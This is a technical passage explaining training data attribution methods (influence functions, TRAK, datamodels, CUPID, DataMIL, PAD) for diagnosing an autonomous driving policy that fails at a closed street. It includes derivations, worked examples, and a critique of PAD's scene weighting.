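In the fence case, the target could be the action in this one scene, measured by how many metres the planned path extends past the fence. It could be the policy's imitation loss on a failure class, averaged over held-out clips of drivers encountering closed streets. Or it could be a closed-loop outcome, such as how often the car hits the fence in simulated drives.

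These targets can produce different lists of clips. The table gives invented effects of removing three groups of clips and retraining.

| Clips removed | Path beyond the fence (m) | Error on held-out closures (m) | Collisions per 100 drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers steering through gaps in half-closed streets | −6.0 | −0.1 | −4 |
| Drivers stopping smoothly at red lights | +0.5 | +0.6 | +1 |
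| Drivers braking late behind a queue | 0.0 | −0.2 | −9 |

The gap clips matter most for the path, because the policy plans to go between two panels. The red-light clips matter most for the error on held-out closures, because much of a closure clip shows a car slowing down and waiting. The late-braking clips don't change the first plan, but they affect what the car does once it is near the fence. Engineers would use the path as the target to explain a single crash and the collision rate to prevent more crashes.

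Most attribution methods also need a target that changes smoothly with the policy's parameters. Whether the car stops is a yes-or-no result, so a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves it the same and its derivative is zero. For image classifiers, *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for a wrong one. For a policy that scores candidate paths, such as DrivoR, the equivalent is the score of the path through the fence minus the score of the best candidate that stops short. If no candidate stops short, the distance beyond the fence is a better target. For safety limits, *IF-CPS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a smoothed measure of how far a controller exceeds them.

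### Similarity search as a baseline

Searching for similar clips is the way to find candidates that takes the least computation. The engineer runs every training clip through the policy, records the activations at one layer, and lists the clips whose activations are closest to those from the fence scene. The engineer can then quickly see whether the training set contains near-duplicates, mislabelled clips or any closed streets.

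However, similarity doesn't show whether a clip made the action more or less likely. A clip of a driver stopping at a fence may look almost the same for several seconds as one of a driver steering around the end of a fence, yet the two train the policy towards opposite responses. Ilyas and colleagues found that the training images that most help or most harm a prediction tend to look like the test image, but the helpful ones usually share its class and the harmful ones usually don't. For robots, *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that the highest- and lowest-ranked training examples often come from the same robot or dataset.

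In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) compared their attribution method, also called TRAK, with nearest-neighbour search by retraining a network without the examples each method selected. The network matched images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs it had not trained on, they removed 400 training examples, less than 0.5% of the training set, and retrained it. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours lowered the network's similarity score for the pair by 0.11 on average, while removing the 400 examples with the highest TRAK scores lowered it by 0.36.

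Another experiment used TRAK to trace facts that a language model had learned. Removing the training texts that state those facts reduced the model's accuracy on them by 12%, while removing the texts that TRAK selected reduced it by 34%. Other texts evidently mattered more than the ones that state the facts, even though those are the obvious candidates, as clips of fences are for the blocked road. Similarity search is still a useful baseline, because an attribution method that needs more computation is worth using only if removing the clips it selects changes the policy more than removing the nearest neighbours does.

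### Deriving the influence function

The influence function, a tool from robust statistics, estimates how the target would change if one clip had slightly more weight in training. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss over all $N$ clips, $\ell_i(\theta)$ the loss on clip $i$, and $\hat\theta$ the parameters that minimise $L$. Giving clip $i$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the minimum to

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\,\big[L(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)\big]$$

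At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla L(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so we can differentiate both sides with respect to $\epsilon$ and then set $\epsilon=0$. That gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}+\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)=0
\quad\Rightarrow\quad
\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

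where $H=\nabla^2L(\hat\theta)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The chain rule then gives the effect on a target $b(\theta)$:

$$I_i=\frac{db}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-\nabla b(\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

The target gradient $\nabla b$ measures how strongly each parameter affects the target. It is the same for every clip, so the engineer computes it once. The clip gradient $\nabla\ell_i$ points in the direction in which the clip's loss rises fastest. Giving the clip extra weight pushes the parameters the opposite way, which is why the score has a minus sign. If the policy already reproduces the clip perfectly, the clip gradient is zero and so is the score.

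The inverse Hessian adjusts for how strongly the other clips constrain the parameters. One clip can move the parameters a long way where the loss is nearly flat, but only a little where it curves steeply, because moving them there would raise the loss on many other clips. This adjustment is important for rare situations such as closed streets, because few clips constrain the parameters that matter only there.

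In the original training set, each clip has weight $1/N$, so removing clip $i$ means setting $\epsilon=-1/N$:

$$b_{\text{without }i}-b_{\text{with }i}\approx-\frac{I_i}{N}=\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla b^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$$

The two minus signs cancel. If the target is the distance beyond the fence, a positive $I_i$ means extra weight on the clip lengthens this distance and removing the clip shortens it. For a clip the policy has not trained on, $\epsilon$ is $+1/N$. Sign conventions vary, and Park and colleagues write the influence function without the minus sign. It is therefore sensible to test any software on an example small enough to solve by hand.

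### A worked example

Suppose a policy has a single parameter $\beta$ and brakes with force $\beta x$, where $x$ is the strength of its internal signal for a barrier. The driver in each clip brakes with force $y$. The training set has three invented clips, $(x,y)=(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(1,0)$. In the third, the driver saw a barrier but did not brake, perhaps because there was room to pass. The loss on each clip is $\tfrac12(\beta x-y)^2$, and its average over the clips is lowest at

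$$\beta=\frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2}=\frac{1+4+0}{1+4+1}=\frac56$$

We want to estimate how much harder the policy would brake without the third clip. The target is $\beta$, so its gradient is 1. The Hessian is the average of $x^2$, which is $6/3=2$. The gradient of the third clip's loss is $x(\beta x-y)=5/6$. The influence is $-1\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac56=-0.417$, so removing the clip should increase $\beta$ by $0.417/3=0.139$.

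Refitting on the first two clips gives $\beta=5/5=1$, a rise of 0.167. The estimate of 0.139 has the right sign but is too small, because it uses the curvature of the loss with all three clips included. Removing the third clip reduces $\sum x^2$ from 6 to 5, which lowers the curvature, so $\beta$ moves further than estimated. Statisticians call a clip's share of the curvature its leverage, which is $x_i^2/\sum x^2=1/6$ for the third clip. Because the loss is quadratic, dividing the estimate by one minus the leverage gives the exact answer, $0.139/(5/6)=0.167$.

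| Clip removed | Leverage | Estimated change in $\beta$ | Change after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/6 | −0.028 | −0.033 |
| (2, 2) | 4/6 | −0.111 | −0.333 |
| (1, 0) | 1/6 | +0.139 | +0.167 |

The error can also change the ranking. The third clip has the largest estimated effect, but after refitting, the second matters twice as much as the third. The second clip's leverage is 4/6, so its estimate is too small by a factor of three. A clip has high leverage when few others constrain the same parameters, which may well be true of the only ten closed-street clips in a million. Influence scores could therefore understate the importance of the clips that concern this engineer. TRAK leaves out the leverage correction because Park and colleagues found that it made little difference on their image and text datasets, but this may not hold for very rare clips.

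Adding up the scores of several clips can give an even less accurate estimate. The estimates for the first two clips sum to −0.139, but removing both leaves only the driver who didn't brake, so $\beta$ falls from 0.833 to zero.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is smooth and curves upwards in every direction. Large networks violate these assumptions, since engineers often stop training early and many directions in parameter space are almost flat. Damping, a common fix for the flat directions, adds a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian. Park and colleagues note that influence functions work well for linear and other simple models but can perform poorly for deep networks.

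### Making the calculation affordable

DrivoR has about 40 million parameters, so its Hessian has $1.6\times10^{15}$ entries, far too many to store. To avoid storing it, TRAK first shrinks each gradient to a few thousand numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix, which approximately preserves the inner products between gradients. It then replaces the Hessian with the uncentred covariance matrix of the shrunken gradients.

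For a policy with one output and a squared loss, the estimated effect of removing clip $i$ becomes

$$\Delta b\approx\phi_b^{\top}\,(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\,\phi_i\,r_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the shrunken gradient of the policy's output on clip $i$, $\phi_b$ is the corresponding gradient for the target, the rows of $\Phi$ are the $\phi_i$ of all the clips, and $r_i$ is the policy's error on clip $i$. In the three-clip example the gradients need no shrinking, and the formula gives $1\times\tfrac16\times1\times\tfrac56=0.139$, as before. With 4,000 numbers per gradient, the matrix to invert has 16 million entries, and the gradients of a million clips take about 16 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Computing each clip's gradient takes one backward pass through the network.

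Training runs differ randomly in ways that no clip explains, so TRAK averages over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data. To test the scores, Park and colleagues trained networks on 100 random halves of a training set and checked how well the scores predicted the ranking of the networks' outputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the rank correlation was 0.355 when TRAK used 100 independently trained networks. It was 0.329 when TRAK used 100 checkpoints (saved states) from only five training runs, so a twentieth of the training runs gave most of the accuracy. Both correlations are higher than those of earlier gradient methods but still modest, and a single clip's score is a rough estimate.

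Using only some of the network's layers also saves computation. *PAD* (Xu, Guo et al., 2026) computes gradients only for the layers of a driving policy that produce the path. This makes sense if probes have shown that the policy represents the fence but the planner doesn't use that information. If the image network never detects the fence, the relevant clips are those that influenced the image network, and gradients from the planner alone could miss them.

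A planned path consists of many numbers, so the engineer also has to choose which gradient to compute for each clip. For diffusion policies, which start from random noise, *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradient of the squared size of the noise that the network predicts, instead of the more obvious choice, the gradient of the training loss. It found that the training loss worked poorly, because the top-ranked examples rarely resembled the situations they were supposed to explain. Resemblance is a weak test for the reasons above, but *CUPID* also cites research on image generators in which the substitute predicted the effects of removing examples better than the training loss did.

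### Learning the effects from many retrainings

Datamodels take a more direct route. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and recorded every network's margin on each test image. For each test image, they then fitted a linear regression:

$$\hat b(S)=w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of images a network trained on, and $w_i$ is the estimated effect of including image $i$. The regression penalises large weights, which sets many of them to zero. This assumes that most training images have no effect on a given prediction.

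The formula is very simple compared with the process of training a network, but its predictions were accurate. When the researchers removed chosen groups of images and retrained, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96. They also used the weights to estimate the smallest number of training images whose removal would make retrained networks misclassify a given test image. For a fifth of the test images they examined, removing fewer than 40 was enough. The best of the other methods, which included influence functions and similarity search, gave an estimate of more than 600.

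Datamodels have two advantages for rare driving situations. The target does not have to be smooth, so it can be a yes-or-no outcome such as whether the car hits the fence. Each clip is also in about half of the training runs, however rare its situation, so the regression estimates the effect of a closed-street clip from as many runs with and without it as for any other clip.

The drawback is the number of training runs. Each CIFAR-10 network took only 17 seconds to train on one processor, but training a driving policy 300,000 times is impractical. An engineer could instead estimate the effects of groups of clips. A regression on 30 groups has only 31 unknowns, so perhaps a hundred retrainings of a small policy would be enough, depending on how much the results vary between runs. The engineer would have to choose the groups beforehand, and could use similarity search or influence scores to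 help.

### Why imitation loss is a poor target for driving

The engineer usually can't compute an imitation loss for the scene that failed, because the log records the car driving at the fence but not what a good driver would have done. The engineer can use held-out clips from other closed streets, but the loss then penalises any safe response that differs from the recorded one. If the recorded driver turned left, an equally safe right turn counts as a large error. The loss also gives equal weight to every moment of a clip, so a long wait at a barrier can outweigh the two seconds in which the driver decided to stop. The closed-loop results for VaVAM also showed that a plan can be close to the human path and still lead to a collision.

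Agia and colleagues instead estimate each demonstration's effect on the outcome of whole runs. They give each run $\tau$ a return $R(\tau)$ of 1 for success and −1 for failure, and use the expected return $J$ as the target. Its gradient seems to require differentiating through the physical world, but a standard identity from reinforcement learning avoids this:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

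Here $a_t$ is the action that the policy took in situation $s_t$. Substituting this gradient for $\nabla b$ in the influence function gives

$$I_J(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t I(\xi,a_t)\Big]$$

where $I(\xi,a_t)$ is the influence of demonstration $\xi$ on the log-probability of action $a_t$. A demonstration scores well if extra weight on it would make the actions in successful runs more likely, and badly if it would do the same for failed runs. In an invented example, extra weight on a clip of a driver passing through a gap raises the total log-probability by 0.6 in a drive that hits the fence and by 0.2 in one that stops safely. The average over the two drives is $(-0.6+0.2)/2=-0.2$, so the clip is estimated to be harmful.

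The estimate is noisy with few runs, but ranking demonstrations requires less precision than measuring their effects. In simulation, the rankings settled after 25 to 50 runs on two tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. Scoring a whole training set takes about as much computation as training the policy.

### CUPID's results on a robot arm

Agia and colleagues tested their method, CUPID, on robot manipulation, not driving. In the experiment most relevant to causal confusion, a real robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf. If another book lay on top, the arm had to pull vertically to keep the top book from falling. Otherwise it could pull horizontally. Of the 120 demonstrations, 60 showed a book with nothing on top against a white background, 20 showed a book with another on top against a white background, and 40 showed a book with another on top against a dark background. The white background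 therefore usually accompanied a horizontal pull, and the trained policy often pulled horizontally when the background was white.

This policy succeeded in 44% of 25 trials. After the researchers removed half of the demonstrations according to CUPID's scores and retrained, the success rate was 84%. CUPID mainly removed horizontal pulls in front of a white background. Demo-SCORE, which learns to distinguish situations in failed runs from those in successful ones, appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book. An engineer who looks for common features in crash footage could make the same mistake and conclude that fences cause the failure.

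In another experiment, the arm had to tuck a box under a shelf. Eighty demonstrations showed it sliding the box, and 40 showed it picking the box up first. A later change to the weight distribution inside the box made sliding unreliable, and the policy failed every trial. Policies trained on demonstrations chosen with CUPID succeeded in 84–88% of trials. Two methods that favour consistent demonstrations did not fix the problem, because the pick-up demonstrations varied more, so they looked like lower-quality data.

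This result is odd because the policy had no successful runs to learn from. If every run fails, $R(\tau)$ is always −1 and the exact formula averages to zero, since making some actions more likely makes others less likely. The useful ranking probably comes from the approximation that replaces the log-probability. In effect, this approximation gives the lowest scores to the demonstrations that most support what the robot did. Such a ranking could still be informative for a policy that hits the fence in every drive, but it would not estimate the effect on the success rate. The engineer can avoid the problem by varying the gap in the fence until the car stops in some drives and not in others. A policy that always produces the same path also needs added randomness, because the formula depends on the probabilities of its actions.

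In simulated tasks, the benefit of removing demonstrations depended on the data. On one task, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance, while on another, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. These datasets were far smaller than driving datasets. Each demonstration in a set of 120 has a weight of 1/120, but in a set of a million clips, the effect of any single clip will usually be smaller than the variation between training runs.

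### DataMIL's results with imitation loss

Dass and colleagues give some evidence for using imitation loss as the target. Their method, DataMIL, selects examples from large robot datasets to help with a new task, and its target is the imitation loss on a few held-out demonstrations of that task. On four simulated tasks, they used datamodels to select data with either this loss or the actual success rate as the target. The policies trained on data selected by the loss were only slightly less successful.

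For 50 simulated tasks, the datamodels were fitted to 10,000 small policies, each trained on a random tenth of the data. For larger policies, metagradients were used, which are calculated by working backwards through the training steps to find how the weight of each example affects the target. The calculation covered only the last 100 steps, but the whole process still took three to five times as long as ordinary training.

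| Test | DataMIL (%) | Best similarity-based method (%) | All data or a random selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten simulated tasks (LIBERO) | 37.8 | 36.4 | 27.7 |
| Real robots, average of four settings | 61.0 | 40.0 | 30.9 |

The simulated results are averages over five training runs, and the 1.4-point gap between DataMIL and the best similarity-based method is too small to mean much. The gap on real robots is much larger, but each setting had only one training run per method and 14 to 39 trials. In the simplest real-robot setting, a similarity-based method did better than DataMIL, 57.1% to 50.0%.

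These results are consistent with the case against imitation loss in driving. DataMIL measured the loss on demonstrations of the exact task to be improved, and had to separate useful examples from poor or unrelated ones. For driving, the loss on a few well-chosen street closures would be a much better target than the average loss on ordinary driving. DataMIL also suggests a way to deal with long waits. Doubling the weight of the moments just before the robot grasped an object improved selection on the LIBERO tasks. For a closed street, the equivalent would be the seconds just before the driver starts to brake.

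Dass and colleagues found that scores for single training examples were noisy, so they scored groups of examples. Scoring segments of 15 steps worked best on the medium-sized simulated dataset, while scoring whole demonstrations was more reliable on the largest one. A driving dataset is larger still, which favours scoring whole clips or groups of similar clips.

### A procedure for the blocked road

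An engineer could combine these methods as follows.

1. Build a set of closed streets in simulation, with different barriers and gap widths, so that the policy stops in some drives and fails in others. Set some of the streets aside for later tests.
2. Choose the targets. For the original crash, use the score margin between driving on and stopping, or the distance beyond the fence. For the failure class, use the loss on held-out closures, with extra weight on the moments before braking. For the outcome, use the return from about 100 simulated drives, and record collisions separately from failures to set off again.
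3. Run a similarity search and watch the closest few hundred clips, noting what each driver did. If no driver stops at a barrier, removing clips is unlikely to teach the policy to do so, and the engineer should score candidate clips from outside the training set instead.
4. Compute shrunken gradients for every clip, using checkpoints from several training runs. Use only the planner's layers if probes have found the fence in the image network's activations, and all layers if they have not.
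5. Check the sign with a clip whose effect is easy to predict. Adding a copy of a held-out closure, for example, should lower the loss on that closure.
6. Add up the scores within groups, such as drivers passing through gaps or drivers waiting at barriers. Keep the groups that rank highly in several training runs, and note which ones matter for only one target.
7. Score the same groups on half-closed streets where the policy correctly drives on, to find out which removals would spoil that behaviour.
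8. Write down the predicted effect of removing each leading group, along with the predictions for an equally large random group and for the nearest neighbours from step 3, before retraining the policy.

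## Testing the estimates by retraining the policy

Suppose the influence scores predict that removing 400 clips of drivers steering through gaps will shorten the path beyond the fence by six metres (the numbers are invented). To test this, the engineer removes those clips, retrains the policy and measures the new path. One retrained policy is weak evidence, because removing any 400 clips or changing the random seed also changes the policy.

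The engineer therefore also trains policies without 400 randomly chosen clips, uses several seeds for both versions, and compares the averages:

$$\hat\Delta=\bar b(D\setminus T)-\bar b(D\setminus R)$$

Here $T$ is the set of named clips, $R$ is a random set of the same size, and the bar averages over seeds. Drawing a new $R$ for each seed reduces the effect of any one unusual draw. Most of the 400 clips in $R$ will show ordinary driving, so this comparison shows only that the named clips matter more than typical ones. A second comparison uses the 400 nearest neighbours.

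Retraining several times on the unchanged data is also worthwhile. If only three in ten of those policies drive at the fence, a single policy retrained without the clips has a 70% chance of stopping even if removing them had no effect.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much the results vary between runs. In the usual calculation for comparing two averages, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation at the 5% significance level requires about 17 runs of each version. A difference twice as large requires five or six. If EPDMS on navhard has a standard deviation of about one point between runs, detecting a one-point effect would require training 34 policies in total.

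### The linear datamodelling score

A removal test checks one claim. To check a whole attribution method, Park and colleagues defined the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation already given for TRAK. For models trained on $M$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of equal size, it is

$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{b(A(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big)$$

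Here $\tau_i$ is the method's score for clip $i$, signed so that a positive score means including the clip raises $b$, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. If four subsets are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 by summed score and 1, 3, 2, 4 after retraining, the LDS is 0.8. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 trained models are enough when the result is averaged over many test examples.

The LDS uses only ranks, so a method can do well on it and still get the size of every effect wrong, as Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Data Attribution*. An engineer needs to know whether removing clips shortens the path by six metres or by 60 centimetres. The test also reveals little about what the policy does without rare clips, because random subsets seldom leave all of them out. If the training set has ten clips of closed streets, a random half usually contains between two and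 eight of them, and only about one in a thousand such halves contains none.

Training noise lowers the score too. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of the effect for the ordinary correlation, and the rank correlation behaves almost identically in their tests:

$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

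$R$ is the number of seeds per subset, $\rho$ is the correlation without noise, and $\lambda$ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. The median $\lambda$ was 3.43 for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, and 0.19 and 0.39 for two language tasks. With $\lambda$ at 3.43, a perfect attribution method would reach a correlation of only 0.48 with one seed per subset and 0.77 with five. Noise in the test, as well as errors in the attribution scores, may therefore have lowered TRAK's correlation of 0.355 on CIFAR-10.

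Vary and colleagues correct for this by training on each subset at least twice, estimating the noise from the differences between those runs, and subtracting it. With this correction, two seeds per subset reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer trained models. A separate correction for the number of subsets made 32 subsets as accurate as 96. Vary and colleagues average over many test examples, which reduces sampling error considerably, so someone with a single fence scene would need more subsets.

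### Why the effect of one clip disappears

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often the effect of a single training example can be distinguished from random variation between training runs. They trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 CIFAR-10 images, with and without each training image, and tested whether the loss on each test image changed. The average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for CIFAR-10 when the initial parameters varied between runs, and 0.025 and 0.49 when only the order of the training batches varied.

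Even these p-values are probably too low, because the test pairs each of 50 saved networks with each of 50 others and treats the 2,500 differences as independent. An image in a set of 500 also carries 2,000 times the weight of a clip in a set of a million. Nguyen and colleagues did find some pairs with a consistent effect, and recommend trusting attribution only for those.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that such results reflect a weak signal and aren't evidence that influence functions are wrong. In a hypothetical example, removing one clip shortens the path by a centimetre, and the standard deviation between runs is 50 centimetres. Detecting that effect takes about 39,000 runs of each version, with and without the clip. If the effects of 100 such clips add up to a metre, five or six runs of each version are enough to detect the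 effect of removing them all.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models and study how removing an example changes that distribution. They prove that influence functions approximate this change after long training, provided that training settles into local minima and some technical conditions hold. The usual derivation makes the stronger assumption of a single minimum, so their result helps explain why influence scores can be useful for large networks. Because the result concerns a distribution, the scores describe what tends to happen over many runs and may not predict the outcome of the next one.

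Removing a training example can also change the spread of the retrained models' predictions without moving their average. In a simple regression task, removing one data point moved the average prediction most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made the retrained models' predictions vary widely. In the fence case, suppose every policy trained on the full data stops two metres short. Without one clip, half the policies stop five metres short and the other half drive one metre past the fence. The average is still two metres short, so a score based on the average would be zero for a clip whose removal makes half the policies crash. The engineer should therefore record the share of runs that fail as well as the average path.

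*f-INE* (2025) accounts for randomness in training by defining influence as a hypothesis test between the results of training with and without an example. Its scores were much more consistent between runs than ordinary influence scores.

### When clips matter only together

Testing groups gives a stronger signal, but adding up separate effects can mislead, as in the earlier three-clip example. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a small example with four groups of training data:

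$$v(S)=\mathbf 1\{S\text{ contains 1 or 2}\}\cdot\mathbf 1\{S\text{ contains 3 or 4}\}$$

Suppose group 1 shows barriers by day, group 2 barriers by night, group 3 drivers waiting behind trucks, and group 4 drivers waiting behind hay bales. The policy stops at the fence ($v=1$) if it has learned both to recognise a barrier and to wait. Removing any single group changes nothing, so all four effects are zero. The car drives on if groups 1 and 2 are both removed, but it still stops if groups 1 and 3 are removed.

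Scores that average over many subsets don't solve this. The four groups have interchangeable roles in the formula, so a fair method gives them equal scores, and the sum for 1 and 2 equals the sum for 1 and 3. The engineer can check two suspect groups $A$ and $B$ by removing each alone and then both, and computing

$$\text{interaction}=\Delta_{AB}-\Delta_A-\Delta_B$$

A value clearly different from zero means adding the scores gives the wrong prediction for that pair. Estimating this value takes more seeds than estimating a single effect because it combines the noise of four averages, including the average for policies trained on unchanged data.

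### Policy-Aware Data Valuation

Policy-Aware Data Valuation (PAD), which Xu and colleagues published in November 2026, applies influence scores to driving policies and tests the scores by retraining. It selects clips from SimScale, a pool of 208,413 synthetic clips, to add to a real training set.

PAD starts with a policy trained on real clips only. The policy plans a path in each of 4,000 held-out real scenes and receives an EPDMS of $s_j$ on scene $j$. PAD converts this into a weight that says how far the score lies above or below the average:

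$$A_j=\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 4,000 scores. The influence formula, with gradients shrunk to 2,048 numbers, then gives $g_{ij}$, the predicted fall in imitation loss on scene $j$ if clip $i$ gains a little weight. The value of the clip is

$$\psi_i=\sum_j A_j\,g_{ij}$$

PAD adds up the weighted scene gradients before it processes any clip, so it solves one system of equations for the whole pool and avoids computing about 834 million separate values of $g_{ij}$. The engineer adds the clips with the highest $\psi_i$ to the real data and retrains the full policy.

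The policy DiffusionDrive scored 88.3 on the standard test set, NavTest, when trained with the best quarter of the pool, up from 84.8 with real data alone. It scored 85.5 with the whole pool and 85.7 with a random quarter. Two other planners also improved with their own best quarter, LTF from 79.1 to 85.6 and MeanFuser from 84.2 to 86.7.

The 2.6-point lead over a random quarter is better evidence for PAD than the 3.5-point gain over real data. DiffusionDrive's progress sub-score rose from 87.6 to 96.6, which adds about 2.6 points to EPDMS, but it rose just as much with random clips. Oddly, adding all the synthetic data without selection lowers LTF's progress score from 95.1 to 87.1 but raises DiffusionDrive's to 96.5. Differences in evaluation settings between rows could cause this, and would affect the comparison with real data most.

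On navhard, DiffusionDrive's score rose from 27.9 to 32.9 with PAD, compared with 29.2 with a random quarter of the pool and 31.3 with the whole pool. AutoScale, a rival selection method, has a higher reported score of 33.5, but it used 100,000 synthetic clips, about twice as many as PAD. Xu and colleagues took that score from AutoScale's paper because its code and weights are not public, so the comparison is not controlled. They trained each policy with a single seed, and the 0.6-point gap between the two methods is smaller than the usual variation between runs on navhard.

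### The five-group removal test

To test the values themselves, Xu and colleagues sorted the pool by $\psi$ and cut it into five equal groups. They removed each group in turn, retrained DiffusionDrive for 20 epochs from the same starting checkpoint, and compared each retrained policy with one trained on the whole pool, which scored 84.31. The table gives the changes in score, in points.

| Group removed | EPDMS | 95% interval | No at-fault collision | Drivable ground | Smoothness (EC) |
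|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest values | +0.70 | +0.24 to +1.16 | +0.15 | +0.26 | +4.84 |
| Second lowest | +1.41 | +0.97 to +1.85 | +0.78 | +0.72 | +4.47 |
| Middle | −0.05 | −0.52 to +0.42 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.53 |
| Second highest | −0.40 | −0.86 to +0.07 | +0.42 | +0.17 | −5.72 |
| Highest values | −1.30 | −1.76 to −0.86 | −0.15 | +0.35 | −14.95 |

The rank correlation between a group's value and the effect of removing it is −0.900, close to the perfect −1. The main reported p-value, 0.037, comes from an approximation suited to larger samples. Five groups can be ranked in only 120 ways, and five of those rankings give a correlation of −0.9 or lower, so the exact one-sided p-value is 5/120, or 0.042. The exact two-sided p-value, which also counts equally strong positive correlations, is 0.083. Xu and colleagues give both exact values in their supplement.

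Each row in the table is a single training run, and the intervals come from resampling the test scenes, so they show how the score would vary on other scenes but not with another seed. If NavTest scores differ by about a point between runs, another set of seeds could easily put the five groups in a different order. Retraining several times, each time without a different random fifth of the pool, would have shown how large an effect to expect by chance.

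Among the sub-scores, the changes in smoothness follow the predicted order perfectly, but the rank correlation is only −0.5 for collisions and −0.1 for staying on drivable ground. Removing the most valuable group of clips lowered smoothness by 14.95 points. By the EPDMS formula, that alone would lower the overall score by about 1.7 points, which is more than it actually fell. The test therefore offers some evidence that PAD identifies clips that raise or lower the overall score, but very little that the clips with the highest values make the car safer.

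### Counting the scenes that got worse

An average can rise while the policy gets worse on many individual scenes, so Xu and colleagues also count scene-level regressions. If $q_n$ is the new policy's EPDMS on scene $n$ and $q_n^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy's, the regression footprint is the share of scenes where the score fell:

$$R=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[q_n-q_n^{\text{ref}}<0\big]$$

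They call a drop of more than 50 points catastrophic. Such a drop typically means the new policy hits something or leaves the road where the old one did not.

Removing the most valuable group made 3,611 scenes worse, while removing either of the two least valuable groups made 2,508 to 2,721 worse, which fits the ranking. The number of catastrophic regressions doesn't follow the ranking as clearly. There were 411 after removing the most valuable group and 310 to 418 after removing either of the two least valuable. Even the removals that raised the average therefore caused hundreds of severe new failures, and one of them caused more than the removal that did the most damage overall.

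Compared with training on real data alone, adding the quarter of the pool selected by PAD made DiffusionDrive perform worse in 11.6% of scenes, LTF in 11.8% and MeanFuser in 13.4%. Adding the whole pool made them perform worse in 32.2%, 44.9% and 51.0% of scenes, respectively. The smaller number of added clips probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the share of scenes with worse performance stayed below 15.8% even with three-quarters of the pool.

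The footprint counts a drop of a tenth of a point the same as a crash, and two policies trained on identical data would also differ on many scenes. An engineer should measure that difference first. If comparing two runs on unchanged data gives 300 catastrophic regressions, a count of 310 after a removal doesn't show that the removal did any harm.

### What PAD does with a failing scene

The formula for $\psi_i$ can penalize clips that would help with rare failures. On a scene where the policy scores below average, $A_j$ is negative. A clip that would lower the imitation loss there has a positive $g_{ij}$, so the product $A_j g_{ij}$ is negative and reduces the clip's value.

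In an invented example with ten scenes, the policy scores 90 on nine of them and zero on the tenth, the blocked road. The mean is 81 and the standard deviation is 27, so each ordinary scene has a weight of $9/27=0.33$ and the blocked road has a weight of $-81/27=-3$.

| Clip | Effect on imitation loss | PAD value |
|---|---|---|
| Driver stops at a fence | Lowers it by 1 on the blocked road | −3.0 |
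| Ordinary driving | Lowers it by 0.1 on each ordinary scene | +0.3 |
| Driver steers through a gap | Raises it by 1 on the blocked road | +3.0 |

PAD would rank the harmful clip first and the repair last. If the same pattern held in a larger set of scenes, the weight on the single failure would be even more negative.

Negative weights are sound in CUPID, which applies them to the actions that the robot took in failed runs. PAD instead computes its gradients from the reference path in each scene, which is the path the policy should have taken. A negative weight therefore favours clips that move the policy away from the correct path.

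This is consistent with the gains on NavTest, where ordinary scenes dominate the average. A clip that helps with a failing scene can still have a positive total if it also helps with many others. But a clip that helps only in a rare situation that the policy handles badly will tend to rank low, and the engineer needs that kind of clip to fix the blocked-road failure.

One simple change would be to weight each scene by how much room it has for improvement:

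$$\psi_i'=\sum_j\frac{100-s_j}{100}\,g_{ij}$$

In the invented example, the clip of the driver stopping would get +1, the ordinary clip +0.09 and the gap clip −1. This formula is only a suggestion and would need the same removal tests as any other. It could also give high values to clips that resemble scenes where the score is low for a bad reason, such as the evaluator wrongly penalising a human path.

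### Whether a clip's value depends on the policy

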